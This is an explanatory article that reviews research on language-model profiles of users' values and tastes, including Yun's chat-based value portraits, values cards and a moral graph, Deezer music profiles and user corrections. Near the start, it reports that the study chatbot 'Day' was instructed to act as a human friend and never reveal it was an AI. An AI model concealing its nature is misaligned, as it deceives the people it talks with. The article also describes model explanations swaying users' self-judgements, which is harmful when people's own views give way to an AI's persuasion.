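A viewer can check an interest label such as "dishwasher repair" against three videos, but no single record shows a person's values. Psychologists usually use questionnaires to ask people about their values. In *AI and My Values*, Yun and colleagues compared a model's descriptions of 20 participants with the participants' questionnaire answers. They also asked the participants to judge three kinds of portrait that language models had made from about a month of casual chats.

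### The chats and the questionnaire

The participants talked to "Day", a chatbot that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, in the summer of 2025. On average, each person sent 159 messages over 24 days, with a range of 7 to 52 days. Day's instructions were to behave like a close friend with a body and feelings, and never to identify itself as an AI. They did not mention values, so people talked about work, friends and dinner instead of describing themselves. Models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family produced the portraits. All of these models are much weaker than those of late 2026.

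Participants also filled in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's revised Portrait Values Questionnaire. Its 57 statements, three for each of 19 values, describe an imaginary person, such as "It is important to her to care for nature." Respondents rate how similar they are to that person, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* sorts the values into four broader groups: openness to change; concern for others and for nature; success and power; and security, tradition and obedience to rules.

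Some people give high ratings to nearly everything, so the scoring corrects for this:

value score = average of the three answers − average of all 57 answers

Suppose Nadia rates the three statements about nature 5, 4 and 6, and her average for the whole questionnaire is 4.2. Her score for nature is 5.0 − 4.2 = +0.8. Her brother gives the same three ratings but averages 5.3 overall, so his score is −0.3, which means nature matters less to him than other things do on average.

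Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested the questionnaire on 53,472 people. The questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most groups. Reliability means that a person's answers about the same value tend to agree. People can answer consistently and still describe the person they would like to be. Yun and colleagues asked participants to avoid this but acknowledge that self-reports are biased.

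### A graph of what people had talked about

The first portrait was a graph of topics from the person's chats, about 110 per participant. The graph sorted the topics into six areas of life, such as work and leisure, and used colour to show how positively the person had spoken about each one. Clicking a topic showed the messages behind it and the model's reasoning.

Participants gave an average rating of 3.95 out of 5 when asked whether the graph accurately represented their values. Several said it showed connections they had not noticed. But people remember what they talked about and can easily recognise those topics in a graph, so the rating may partly measure how well the graph matched their conversations. One participant pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, Day's impression of her could come only from her job. Another compared herself to the moon, because we see only one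 side of it.

No user rated a decoy graph that kept their real topics but changed which ones it showed as important, so it is unclear how much of the 3.95 rating reflects the model's judgement.

### Answers in the participant's voice

For the second portrait, a model answered five questions as if it were the participant. Two questions were the same for everyone, one about wealth and the duties of the rich and one about whether strong communities or individual freedom matter more. Each participant had written the other three as questions they would ask someone who might become a friend.

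Each question had four answers, in random order and without labels. One was based on the person's chats, including a written user profile drawn from them. Another was based only on the 19 scores from the questionnaire. The third used random scores, and for the fourth, the model had to take the opposite of the person's views. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how much each answer was like them:

| Basis of the answer | Wealth | Community or freedom | Own questions | Alignment score |
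|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 | 77% |
| Questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 | 73% |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 | 51% |
| Opposite views | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 | 35% |

The alignment score is a rescaled average rating:

alignment score = (average rating − 1) / 5 × 100%

A score of 77% therefore means an average rating of about 4.85, not that 77% of the answers were right. The 51% for random values is almost exactly the middle of the scale.

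The chat-based answers scored 26 percentage points higher than the decoys, which were based on random values. This gap equals 1.3 points on the six-point scale. It is good evidence that participants could tell the two apart, but it probably overstates how much the model had learned about each person's values. Real people share many values, so answers based on another participant's chats would probably have scored higher than the decoys. The chat-based answers could also copy the person's way of writing and mention details from their life. One participant recognised her "exact words", and another said a mention of national parks and a fear of heights made an answer feel personal.

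Yun and colleagues deliberately let the rating combine opinion and style, because people in their pilot tests judged both at once, so an answer could score well by sounding right. One participant had asked about the other person's type on the MBTI, a popular personality test. The chat-based answer was INFJ, and she rated it 6 out of 6 although her type is ENFJ. She thought the mistake was fair because Day knew her only from a chatroom and could not see that she was outgoing.

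The chat-based answers scored four percentage points higher than those based on 19 numbers, or a fifth of a point on the rating scale. With 20 people and ratings that varied by more than a point, this difference could easily be chance. A month of conversation may have added little to what a 20-minute questionnaire captured, at least for questions like these.

### How well the model predicted the questionnaire

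For the third portrait, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the chats and answered all 57 statements as the participant would. The model did not see the participant's own answers, so this tested how accurately it could predict people's descriptions of themselves, not their behavior.

Across the 19 values, the model's scores had a rank correlation of about 0.58 with the participants' scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. On single statements, the model matched the participant's rating 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time.

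If two ratings from 1 to 6 are each picked at random, they match in 6 of the 36 equally likely pairs (16.7%) and are within one point of each other, counting matches, in 16 (44.4%). The model did better than chance on both measures.

Most people agree that it is important to help those close to them, and ratings that cluster at one end of the scale match by chance more often than evenly spread ratings. Suppose Nadia and a model each independently give a 4 with a probability of 20%, a 5 with 40% and a 6 with 40%. Their ratings will match 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 36% of the time. They will differ by more than one point only if one is a 4 and the other a 6, which happens 16% of the time, so 84% will be within one point. Both figures are higher than the study's averages, although the model's ratings are not based on any information about Nadia.

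Weighted kappa is a measure that allows for this:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference observed / average squared difference expected by chance)

To find the difference expected by chance, researchers pair the model's ratings with the participants' ratings at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the model did no better than this random pairing. These were the two strongest values and the five weakest:

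| Value | Same rating | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Obeying rules | 14.3% | 57.1% | 0.12 |
| Wealth | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| A secure society | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Face (public image) | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Independent thinking | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

Independent thinking has one of the highest rates of near matches but the lowest kappa, probably because participants and the model nearly always rated it highly, which left few differences to predict. Participants' own three answers about it also barely agreed with one another, so even a perfect reader of the chats might have done poorly. The average kappa across all 19 values is about 0.25, which is much weaker agreement than one would expect from 63.6% of ratings falling within one point.

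The correlation of 0.58 has a similar problem. If most people in their twenties rank loyalty to friends above power over others, a model could get much of the order right by describing a typical young person. Ahn and colleagues found that predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than a language model's individual predictions. Yun and colleagues do not report how well each person's chart matched the other participants' questionnaires. That comparison would show how much of the 0.58 is specific to the individual.

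Some errors came from confusing similar ideas. One participant had told Day, "I literally exist as if I'm embarrassed to exist." The model concluded with 95% confidence that avoiding shame was very important to her and answered 6. She had answered 3, because she does not care much what others think of her. Other errors came from relying on trivial evidence. The model rated one man's interest in wealth at 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab, but he rated it 5. The model also tended to overstate independence and understate tradition and power.

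### Choosing between two charts

Participants then saw two unlabelled charts of their 19 values, one from their questionnaire and one from the model's answers, and chose the better one. Fifteen chose the questionnaire chart and five chose the model's. If all 20 had chosen at random, 15 or more would have picked the questionnaire chart about 2% of the time.

The questionnaire's chart had an advantage because it summarised what participants had already said about themselves, which makes it more interesting that five of them preferred the model's chart. They chose before reading any of the model's explanations, so these cannot have persuaded them. But a single choice is weak evidence about any one person, because someone who could not tell the charts apart would pick the model's half the time.

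Their reasons suggest that the questionnaire was sometimes at fault. One woman realised she had misread several statements. Another said Koreans like her tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale. Subtracting her average would still leave her scores close together and her chart looking flat. A third participant thought the model did best on statements where his own answer would have been "it depends". They gave these reasons after learning which chart was which, so some may be rationalisations.

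### Values inferred from silence

After the choice, participants could read the model's reasoning for each of the 57 answers. One man had given a 5 to the statement that his country's security and stability are important to him. The model's answer was 2, and its reasoning was that he didn't think about this. The subject had never come up in his chats. After reading the reasoning, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

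People who live in a safe country may care about its stability but have no reason to mention it to a friend, so silence is poor evidence about values like this one. The model reported its confidence, but it had to rate every statement. A system that could answer "no evidence" would avoid some of these mistakes, but its charts would have gaps.

The model can sometimes infer a value that the user has never discussed. Another participant had also given a 5 for national security and had never talked about it. The model gave a 5 as well, based on his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. He was impressed that it had not given a 6, since he had also mentioned the horrors of war. The model had related evidence about him, which it lacked for the other participant.

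### A blind spot or a persuasive explanation

Several participants changed their minds about themselves as they read their portraits, possibly because the model had exposed a blind spot. The man who reconsidered national security also felt that a wish to be rich had shown in his chats, and thought the model might have picked up "what I really believe versus what I want". He said that people answer questionnaires in a way that makes them feel better. If so, casual conversation could reveal something that a questionnaire misses.

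One woman's case seems to support this reading. She had rated caring for nature at 5, but the model gave her a 2, and she accepted that she cared a lot but did little about it. A fact about her own behaviour supported the change, so she was not relying only on the model's rating. Her original answer may still have been correct, since a person can value something without acting on it.

The other reading is that the explanations persuaded people to change their minds. The model wrote them fluently, in the first person and in the participant's style, sometimes in Korean or Chinese. Each participant therefore read an argument about themselves that seemed to be in their own voice. Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, call these changes of mind a clear case of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over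 one's own judgement. They add that several participants noticed the bias in themselves as it happened.

The second reading fits the national security case better, because the model had no evidence there except silence. The study can't distinguish between the two readings in the other cases, because a changed answer looks the same whether the person learned something or gave in, and the researchers had no independent measure of what participants valued.

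An experiment could separate the two readings by giving some people explanations for a rating the model had not given, such as the opposite of its real one. If these changed as many minds as the real explanations did, persuasion would be the better account. Researchers could also repeat the questionnaire a month later, when people remembered less of the explanations' wording, or check the new self-descriptions against later choices. If the new description is more accurate, someone who now says money matters more to them than they first said should be somewhat more likely to pick the better-paid of two jobs.

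The sample also limits what the study can show. The participants were between 20 and 29, with an average age of 23, and the researchers recruited them through personal and professional networks. Many were starting a degree or a career or moving to another country. People at that stage may revise their idea of themselves more easily than older people, and people who know the researchers may rate their system more generously. Yun and colleagues treat their figures as descriptive and do not claim they apply to a wider population.

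On average, participants rated the portraits' fidelity fairly highly, and the model predicted their questionnaire answers moderately well. The paper does not report whether the people whose answers the model predicted best also gave the highest ratings.

### Values cards and the moral graph

A larger study got even higher approval by letting people revise the description. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans who were representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person chose one of three difficult requests to ChatGPT, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, and discussed what ChatGPT should consider in order to answer it well.

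GPT-4 then wrote a "values card", with a title, a short summary and a list of what the person pays attention to when making such a choice. Participants could ask for changes until they were satisfied. About 97% ended up with a card, and 89.1% agreed afterwards that the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. People whose first message sounded like a political slogan were just as likely as others to feel represented.

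A person who has corrected a card is partly endorsing their own words, so the 89.1% approval does not measure how well GPT-4 inferred values without help, as a rating of an unedited portrait would. It could still be the right measure if the aim is to record people's values.

When the system judged a new card equivalent to one from an earlier interview, it showed the participant the earlier card instead, and 95% felt that the shared card represented them well. This was close to a test with decoys, but it does not show how people would have rated an unrelated card.

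Users can approve a statement of their values while disagreeing with part of it, as happened in one published interview. A Christian participant received a card with the value that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant agreed, but only for Christian users, because encouraging other religions would violate the participant's own faith. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide conversations with all users, although the study was meant to collect values that could shape a model's answers to everyone. The participant refused again and, after another reassurance, said, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked them for submitting the value, but the published card does not include the condition.

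Klingefjord and colleagues then combined the cards into a "moral graph", in which a link means that most voters considered one value wiser than another in a particular situation. Participants voted after reading short stories by GPT-4 about someone who moved from one value to the other, judging whether that person had become wiser. Later, participants saw their own value's place in the graph, next to a value that others had voted wiser, and 89% called its position fair.

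GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so the votes have the same weakness as the explanations in the study by Yun and colleagues. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that they don't know how much. They could find out by showing another group the same two cards with a story about the opposite move. If most of that group also said the person had become wiser, the votes would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than the participants' values.

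## Listeners' ratings of music profiles against recommendation accuracy

At the music streaming service Deezer, Sguerra and colleagues asked listeners to rate written profiles of their own taste, then tested how well a recommender could use the same profiles to find other music those listeners had played. Most studies of written profiles measure ratings and accuracy separately. Higher-rated profiles were only slightly more accurate, and the strength of this relationship depends heavily on how the researchers measured ratings and accuracy.

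### Twelve profiles for each listener

People often play whole albums and playlists, so a list of someone's most played tracks may come mostly from one album. Sguerra and colleagues instead took a top track from each of a listener's 15 most played artists, counting only plays longer than 30 seconds.

They repeated this for the last 30, 90, 180 and 365 days. A short window can catch a new interest, but a passing phase can also dominate it. The researchers found that the top tracks changed less between windows as the windows grew longer.

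A language model received each track's title, number of plays, and details such as the artist, country, release year and genres. It was instructed to write one short paragraph that did not focus on the names of tracks and artists. DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2 each wrote profiles. All three are much weaker than the models of late 2026. Each listener had 12 profiles, one for each combination of the four windows and three models.

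The raters were 64 Deezer employees aged 22 to 48, who took part during paid working hours in April 2025. Each read 17 profiles in random order, 12 about themselves and five decoys about other listeners. They rated how well each profile matched their taste, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much").

### One listener's three profiles

In one 90-day window, a listener's top track was a British dance song with 19 plays. Latin pop and reggaeton came next, along with several tracks for sleep or relaxation, including one called "Dog Music (Sleeping Music)". The three models described this listener as follows:

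| Model | Profile in paraphrase | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Mostly electronic music, especially British nu-disco and synthpop; a strong interest in Latin pop, reggaeton and Latin hip hop; a little soul and rock; some music for relaxing or as background | 7 |
| DeepSeek | Mostly electronic music, with two tracks as examples; pop with a Latin influence; some rap and rock | 4 |
| Llama | Lively electronic and pop music with a Latin and Caribbean flavour, with three artists as examples; some calm, atmospheric music | 4 |

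All three models' profiles included the electronic and Latin music. DeepSeek's left out the sleep tracks. Llama's mentioned calm music, but one of its two examples was an instrumental cover of "Feel So Close", a dance track by Calvin Harris. Only Gemini's suggested a purpose for the sleep tracks. Any of these differences might explain the ratings, since Sguerra and colleagues do not report the listener's reasons. The example is atypical, because Llama's profiles had the highest ratings on average.

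### What affected the ratings

Listeners rated their own profiles higher than the decoys, so they recognised something of themselves in the profiles. For the other comparisons, Sguerra and colleagues used the decoy-adjusted rating, which is a listener's rating of a profile minus their median rating of the decoys.

The choice of model had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.006), but the time window did not (p = 0.19). The effect of the model was small, though. The analysis gave an F statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them, of 5.16. From this, one can work out the share of the variation that the model accounts for, leaving aside the effect of the window:

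share = (2 × 5.16) / (2 × 5.16 + 1,076) ≈ 1%

Sguerra and colleagues suspect that the models' writing styles explain the difference. Gemini's profiles averaged 396 characters, DeepSeek's 543 and Llama's 638. Llama often named artists and tracks despite the instructions, and one participant preferred profiles with familiar artists. Another complained that longer, more detailed descriptions contained more invented or misattributed tracks. Llama's profiles still did best despite being the longest, so a few errors may have mattered less to readers than familiar names.

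The lack of a clear effect for the time window is surprising because several podcast listeners in a Spotify study thought that a short period missed their lasting tastes. In that study, *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fabbri, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 47 people profiles based on 90 days of listening. Most found the profiles a reasonable overview but disagreed about how well they captured deeper interests. None of them saw a profile from a longer period, so they might not have liked one any better.

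At Deezer, people whose songs tend to appear together in playlists and collections ("specialists") gave higher ratings than people with broad tastes. Fifteen tracks can more easily cover a narrow taste. Older listeners and people who played older songs also gave higher ratings. A preference for popular music made no clear difference.

Listeners gave lower ratings to profiles based on more rap and higher ratings to those based on more metal. The models that wrote the profiles may not be the cause, since metal fans may enjoy reading about metal or have narrow tastes that are easy to summarise. Sguerra and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations by using doubly robust estimation to compare profiles with an above-median share of a genre with the rest. One statistical model predicts the rating a profile would get in each group. Another predicts how likely the profile was to be in each group,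 given facts such as the listener's age and long-term genre mix. The estimate is sound if either statistical model is right and the researchers have left out no important difference between the groups.

The opposite effects of rap and metal remained for all three language models after this adjustment. Agreement among the models is weaker evidence than agreement across independent samples, because all three described the same 64 people from the same tracks. The adjustment also controlled for the genre mix of the 15 tracks. If that mix included the genre being tested, it would determine each profile's group and leave no comparable profiles in the other group. Sguerra and colleagues do not explain how they handled this. They also could not tell whether the effects came from the language models or from poor genre labels.

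### What 1,076 degrees of freedom imply

The test of models and time windows had 1,076 error degrees of freedom. In an ordinary analysis of this kind, that number is the number of ratings minus the number of group averages, here 12 (three models times four windows). Two calculations are possible:

- Own profiles only: 64 × 12 − 12 = 756
- Own profiles and decoys: 64 × 17 − 12 = 1,076

The analysis therefore almost certainly included the decoys, although Sguerra and colleagues define the adjusted rating only for a person's own profiles. Five in every 17 ratings would then be of profiles that describe a stranger's taste. If people liked Llama's prose no matter whom it described, the decoy ratings would increase the apparent effect of the model. The decoys could also hide a real effect of the time window, since using a longer record of a stranger's listening shouldn't make a profile fit the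 reader better.

The same number implies that the analysis treated all the ratings as independent. Estimating a separate average for each of the 64 participants would have used another 63 degrees of freedom and left 1,013. Subtracting the median decoy rating corrects for people who rate everything highly, but not for people who are easier to describe, who would tend to rate all their own profiles higher.

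Ignoring this could have made the p-value for the model too high, because differences between people add noise that can hide a real difference between models. It could also have made the p-value too low if people disagree about which model writes best, because the test has only 64 people's preferences to generalise from.

The problem is clearer for comparisons between kinds of people, such as specialists and generalists. Each person rated four profiles from each language model. If each pair of those ratings has a correlation of 0.5, the four carry as much information as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent ratings. Sguerra and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling their data, but they do not state whether they resampled people or individual ratings. If they resampled ratings, the uncertainty about specialists and older listeners is larger than they report. They published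 the ratings, so a new analysis could settle this.

### Finding ten tracks among a thousand

Sguerra and colleagues measured predictive accuracy with a text matcher that Deezer had built earlier. *Harnessing High-Level Song Descriptors towards Natural Language-Based Music Recommendation* (Epure, Meseguer Brocal and colleagues, 2024) describes the matcher, which compares the embedding of what someone wants with the embedding of a song's description.

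A slower teacher model helps train the matcher. It reads both texts together, which usually gives better scores but takes too long for every possible pair. Suppose the teacher scores a jazz track 0.9, a blues track 0.8 and a metal track 0.1 for a jazz lover. The matcher learns from the gaps between these scores, so it keeps the blues track close to the jazz track and moves the metal track far away.

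Sguerra and colleagues trained the matcher further on about 100,000 examples built from all the profiles in their study. Each example combined a profile, a track the language model had used to write the profile, and a track the listener had not played that year.

They then tested it on ten tracks the listener had played but no model had used for the profiles, mixed with 1,000 the listener had not played. The main score was recall at 10, the share of the ten played tracks that were ranked in the top ten. A random order would score about 1%.

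For Gemini and Llama, profiles with higher ratings tended to have slightly higher recall. DeepSeek's profiles showed no such link. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that its profiles sometimes included labels from track titles, such as "remastered". Readers found these less meaningful, but a text matcher could use them to find similar titles.

Longer time windows improved recall for Gemini and DeepSeek but had no clear effect on ratings. Recall was also higher for people who preferred popular tracks, but they did not rate their profiles higher. The language model in the study by Gagliano and colleagues also did better for fans of popular artists, so a fan of obscure bands could have an excellent profile and still get poor recommendations.

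### How much the weak link proves

A weak link is what one would expect if ratings and accuracy measured different things. It is also what one would expect if they measured the same thing badly. Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of accuracy)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error. If the true correlation were 0.6, and the ratings and accuracy scores had reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the observed correlation would be about 0.29. Sguerra and colleagues do not report the reliability of either measure. The accuracy scores are probably noisy, because with ten held-out tracks, one more or fewer in the top ten changes a profile's recall by 0.1.

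Another problem is that the matcher was trained on every profile in the test. Training moved each profile closer to the 15 tracks it was based on. Even a badly written profile could therefore end up near the right music, which would hide differences that readers had noticed. The matcher had not been trained to pair a listener's profile with that listener's held-out tracks, but some of those tracks may have been by the same artists as the training tracks. A fairer test would train the matcher on some listeners and test it on others.

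The choice of matcher can also greatly affect the score. In Spotify's podcast study, Fabbri and colleagues tested two ways of using the same written profiles to predict which episodes people would find suitable. Comparing embeddings scored 0.49, about the same as guessing (0.5), while a language model that read the profile scored 0.64. The embedding model had not been trained on podcasts, whereas Deezer's matcher had been trained on music. Still, the result shows that a useful profile can score poorly because of the prediction method.

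The held-out tracks came from the whole year, so the test did not measure how well the profiles predicted what people would play next. This choice also favoured the longest window, as Sguerra and colleagues acknowledge. A 365-day profile covers the same period as the test tracks, while a 30-day profile covers only the last month. The shorter windows might have done better if the test had used the following week's listening.

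The ratings have weaknesses too. Employees of a music service probably know more genre names than most people and may want a colleague's project to succeed. Each also saw 17 profiles, 12 of them their own, so someone who had already read about nu-disco and reggaeton three times could guess that the next such profile was theirs. Such guesses probably widened the gap in ratings between real profiles and decoys, and may have narrowed the differences among the real ones.

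The analysis also combined all the listeners, so the link between ratings and accuracy could reflect differences between people. If specialist listeners are easier both to describe and to predict, ratings and accuracy will rise together even if nobody's favourite profile is their most accurate one. A developer choosing between several profiles of the same listener needs to know whether the one that listener prefers also predicts their choices best. The study has 12 profiles per person, so its data could help answer this.

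Some of the disagreement would probably remain even with better measurements. One participant was sad that the profiles left out carioca funk and Afrobeat, which they love but rarely stream because they don't know how to find good tracks. This listener needs recommendations in those genres, and a profile that included them would describe the listener better. But it would probably score lower in Deezer's test, because few of the held-out tracks would be from those genres.

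### Should there be two profiles?

Sguerra and colleagues worry that listeners will lose trust in a recommender if they do not recognise themselves in its profiles. One solution they suggest is to write two profiles. The listener could read a short, pleasant one, while the recommender uses another that includes every detail that helps with matching, such as "remastered".

The objection is that listeners would then approve a text that does not determine their recommendations. Radlinski and colleagues wanted systems to personalise only from the summary that the user can read. They criticised most research on explaining recommendations for often offering a simplified justification after the fact, and a profile written only for display would have the same fault. Suppose a film service shows Nadia the flattering Profile A but recommends from Profile B. She approves A and keeps getting short films.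 Nothing she can read explains why, and correcting A would not change her recommendations. As with ChatGPT's memory summary, her approval would be no evidence about the text the service uses.

The Deezer results do not show that two profiles are necessary. The weak positive link means that a good rating is a poor guide to accuracy, but it does not mean that one comes at the expense of the other. If a quarter of profiles got high ratings, a quarter predicted well, and the two were unrelated, one profile in 16 would do both. With 12 independent drafts for one listener, the chance of getting at least one such profile would be 54% (1 − (15/16)^12), and with 48 it would be 95%. These figures are optimistic because real drafts resemble one another, but a service could look for a profile that does well on both before using two.

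*Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes Spotify profiles that listeners can read and that several of the company's systems also use. In one test, a language model ranked five tracks, one of which the person went on to play. The score was the average of 1 divided by that track's position, so random ranking would score about 0.46. The model scored 0.66 without a profile, 0.78 with the person's own profile and 0.48 with somebody else's. The profile therefore contained information specific to the person. The Deezer study could have checked for this by also using decoys in its prediction test.

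Spotify gets its best predictions by combining the written profile with an embedding of the person's listening. In a different ranking task, the profile alone scored 0.937, the embedding alone 0.956 and the two together 0.962. If most of the accuracy comes from an embedding, a second written profile for the recommender may add little. But the text listeners see is then only part of what drives their recommendations. According to Spotify's *Taste Profile* help page, the feature affects recommendations only on the Home screen and cannot apply rules such as "never show". Fazelnia and colleagues do not report how well listeners think the profiles fit them.

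*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that shows Instagram and Facebook users a list of their interests and uses the same entries to find and rank videos. In 7,261 ratings, 393 users judged about 88.5% of the displayed interests accurate. The ratings included no decoy interests, so some of those judged accurate may be ones that almost anyone would accept. Guo and colleagues treat whether the recommender acts on a displayed interest as a separate question, which they tested with a randomised experiment. The list covers only part of what the system has learned about a person.

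Writing separate profiles for the listener and the recommender would be easier to defend if both made the same statements and differed only in wording and detail. The listener's version could say "you like British dance music", while the recommender's version listed the artists. If the listener rejected that statement, the service would have to remove it and its associated artists from both versions. The service should also tell listeners that other data affects their recommendations, so that nobody mistakes approval of the summary for approval of the whole system.

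## What happens when users correct the summary

A user who deletes a disliked statement from a profile will probably rate the new version higher, but if the statement was true, the new version may not predict better. To find out whether corrections improve a profile, researchers need to measure ratings and predictive accuracy separately for the same users.

In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, Wojtowicz and colleagues had participants make 20 choices and, in some conditions, let them correct what the program inferred from each one. Participants consistently preferred the summaries that included their corrections. For films, though, one way of correcting did not improve the model's predictions of their choices.

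### From choices to statements and back

An embedding model turned each option into 4,096 numbers. Twenty choices are far too few to learn how much weight a person gives each number, so Wojtowicz and colleagues reduced the numbers to ten dimensions with readable names.

For each pair of options, a language model listed five reasons for choosing each one. It then condensed the reasons into ten qualities, such as suspense, humor and emotional depth for films, or privacy, tradition and moral integrity for dilemmas. For each quality, the model judged which of two options had more of it, and a statistical fit found the direction in the embedding that best matched those judgements.

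Suppose Nadia chooses a thriller over a comedy. The program picks the three dimensions on which the two films differ most and writes a statement for each, such as "You love suspense" or "You aren't into humor." Each statement uses one of five levels, which run from "prefer to skip" to "love" for films and from "downplay" to "prioritize" for dilemmas. The program writes each statement as if the dimension influenced this one choice, so many will be wrong.

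The researchers assigned participants at random to three conditions. In each, they compared two models trained on the same person's choices:

| Condition | What the person did after each choice | Models compared |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only | Nothing, and saw no statements | Ten named dimensions against ten random directions |
| Affirm or remove | Kept or removed each statement | Named dimensions with corrections against the same dimensions without them |
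| Category selection | Could move each statement to any of the five levels | Named dimensions with corrections against the same dimensions without them |

The choice-only condition tests whether the named dimensions are useful. Only the other two test corrections.

To use the corrections, the program turns each level into a number. Suppose the levels count as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, although the real values differ between dimensions. After four of Nadia's choices, the program states in turn that she likes suspense, loves it, likes it and isn't into it. She thinks "like" is right. If she can only affirm or remove statements, she keeps the two correct ones and removes the others, which then count as 0. Her average is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. With category selection, she sets all four to "like" and her average is 1. Removal can therefore weaken a correct inference, because the program treats a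 statement that is too strong the same as an irrelevant one.

The program rescales these averages to match the overall size of the weights it learned from the choices alone. It then looks for the weights that make this total as small as possible:

misfit to the choices + (λ/2) × Σ weight² + (μ/2) × Σ (weight − corrected value)²

The first term is large when the weights give low probabilities to the options the person chose. The second term keeps a few odd choices from producing extreme weights. The third term pulls each weight towards the person's corrections. μ sets the strength of that pull, so the corrections have no effect when μ is 0.

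### Leave-one-out accuracy

To measure leave-one-out accuracy, the program predicts each of a person's 20 choices using a model fitted to the other 19. The accuracy is the share it predicts correctly. This method is useful here because setting aside several of only 20 choices for a test would leave little to learn from.

Suppose Nadia chooses between a short and a long film four times, picking the short one three times and the long one once. A very simple model predicts each choice as whichever length she picked most often in the other three. For each short choice, the other three are two short and one long, so the model correctly predicts "short". For the long choice, the other three are all short, so the model predicts "short" again and is wrong. It gets three out of four right, or 75%.

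With 20 choices, one extra correct prediction raises accuracy by five percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues do not say whether they left out a person's corrections to statements about the choice being predicted. If they kept those corrections, the model had a hint, because the statements depend on which option the person picked. That could have inflated the accuracy gains from corrections.

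### Accuracy, summaries and predictions

After the 20 choices, participants in the two correction conditions compared two unlabelled summaries, one from each model. Each summary used a bar chart to rank the dimensions the person valued most and least. Participants in all conditions also rated the accuracy of one prediction from each model on a scale of 1 to 6.

The summaries and predictions came from models with a fairly high μ, which the researchers had chosen to give cautious previews. They later looked for settings that predicted better. To test these fairly, they chose them using four-fifths of the participants and measured accuracy on the rest, rotating the groups. The table shows accuracy differences, in percentage points, for both the original and the later settings. Positive numbers favor the named dimensions in the choice-only rows and the corrected model in the others.

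| Condition | Accuracy, tuned settings | Accuracy, settings participants saw | Preference for summary | Difference in prediction ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, choice only | +8.1 | +7.3 | not analysed | +1.46 |
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, category selection | +2.3 | +1.1 (not significant) | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Films, choice only | +6.8 | +4.6 | not analysed | +2.17 |
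| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Films, category selection | +2.6 | +0.5 (not significant) | +1.37 | +0.52 |

In the choice-only condition, predictions based on the named dimensions were more accurate than those based on random ones in both domains, and participants rated them higher.

With tuned settings, all three outcomes were also better with corrections on dilemmas, whichever way people made them, and on films when people used category selection. When people could only affirm or remove parts of the film summary, accuracy did not rise, but participants clearly preferred the corrected summary and rated its model's prediction higher. The reported effect size implies a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a true accuracy gain of much more than one point is unlikely.

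The gap is wider for the models that participants judged. At those settings, only one of the four correction conditions, affirm or remove on dilemmas, improved accuracy by more than chance could easily explain. Participants also gave that condition the lowest ratings for both summaries and predictions. Four conditions are too few to show that higher ratings go with lower accuracy, but a developer who relied on the ratings would have picked the wrong condition as the most accurate.

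Having people affirm or remove statements failed on films but gave the largest gain from corrections on dilemmas. The information lost when people remove an exaggerated statement can therefore be at most part of the reason the method failed on films.

Participants may have preferred the corrected summaries because they recognised their own corrections. If Nadia has just told the program several times that she likes suspense, a chart with suspense near the top will look right to her, even if suspense rarely decides what she watches. The values cards in the study by Klingefjord and colleagues had the same advantage. The preference for corrected summaries was about twice as strong for films as for dilemmas. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to put their taste in films into words.

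Corrections helped most when the model had data on only a few choices. As choices accumulated, the models with and without corrections became about equally accurate. Editing a profile may therefore be most useful for new users, who have few recorded choices.

### What the prediction ratings can show

The prediction ratings come closer to a test of behavior than the summary ratings, because people can compare a prediction with what they would choose. But each participant rated only one prediction per model, and the two predictions were about different pairs of options. The program gave priority to new pairs on which the models disagreed and one was confident, but it could not guarantee finding them.

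Testing two models only on the pairs where they disagree magnifies the difference between them. Suppose they make the same prediction for 90 of 100 pairs, and on the other ten the corrected model is right six times and the other model four times. Their accuracy differs by two percentage points across all 100 pairs, but by 20 points (60% against 40%) on the ten disagreements.

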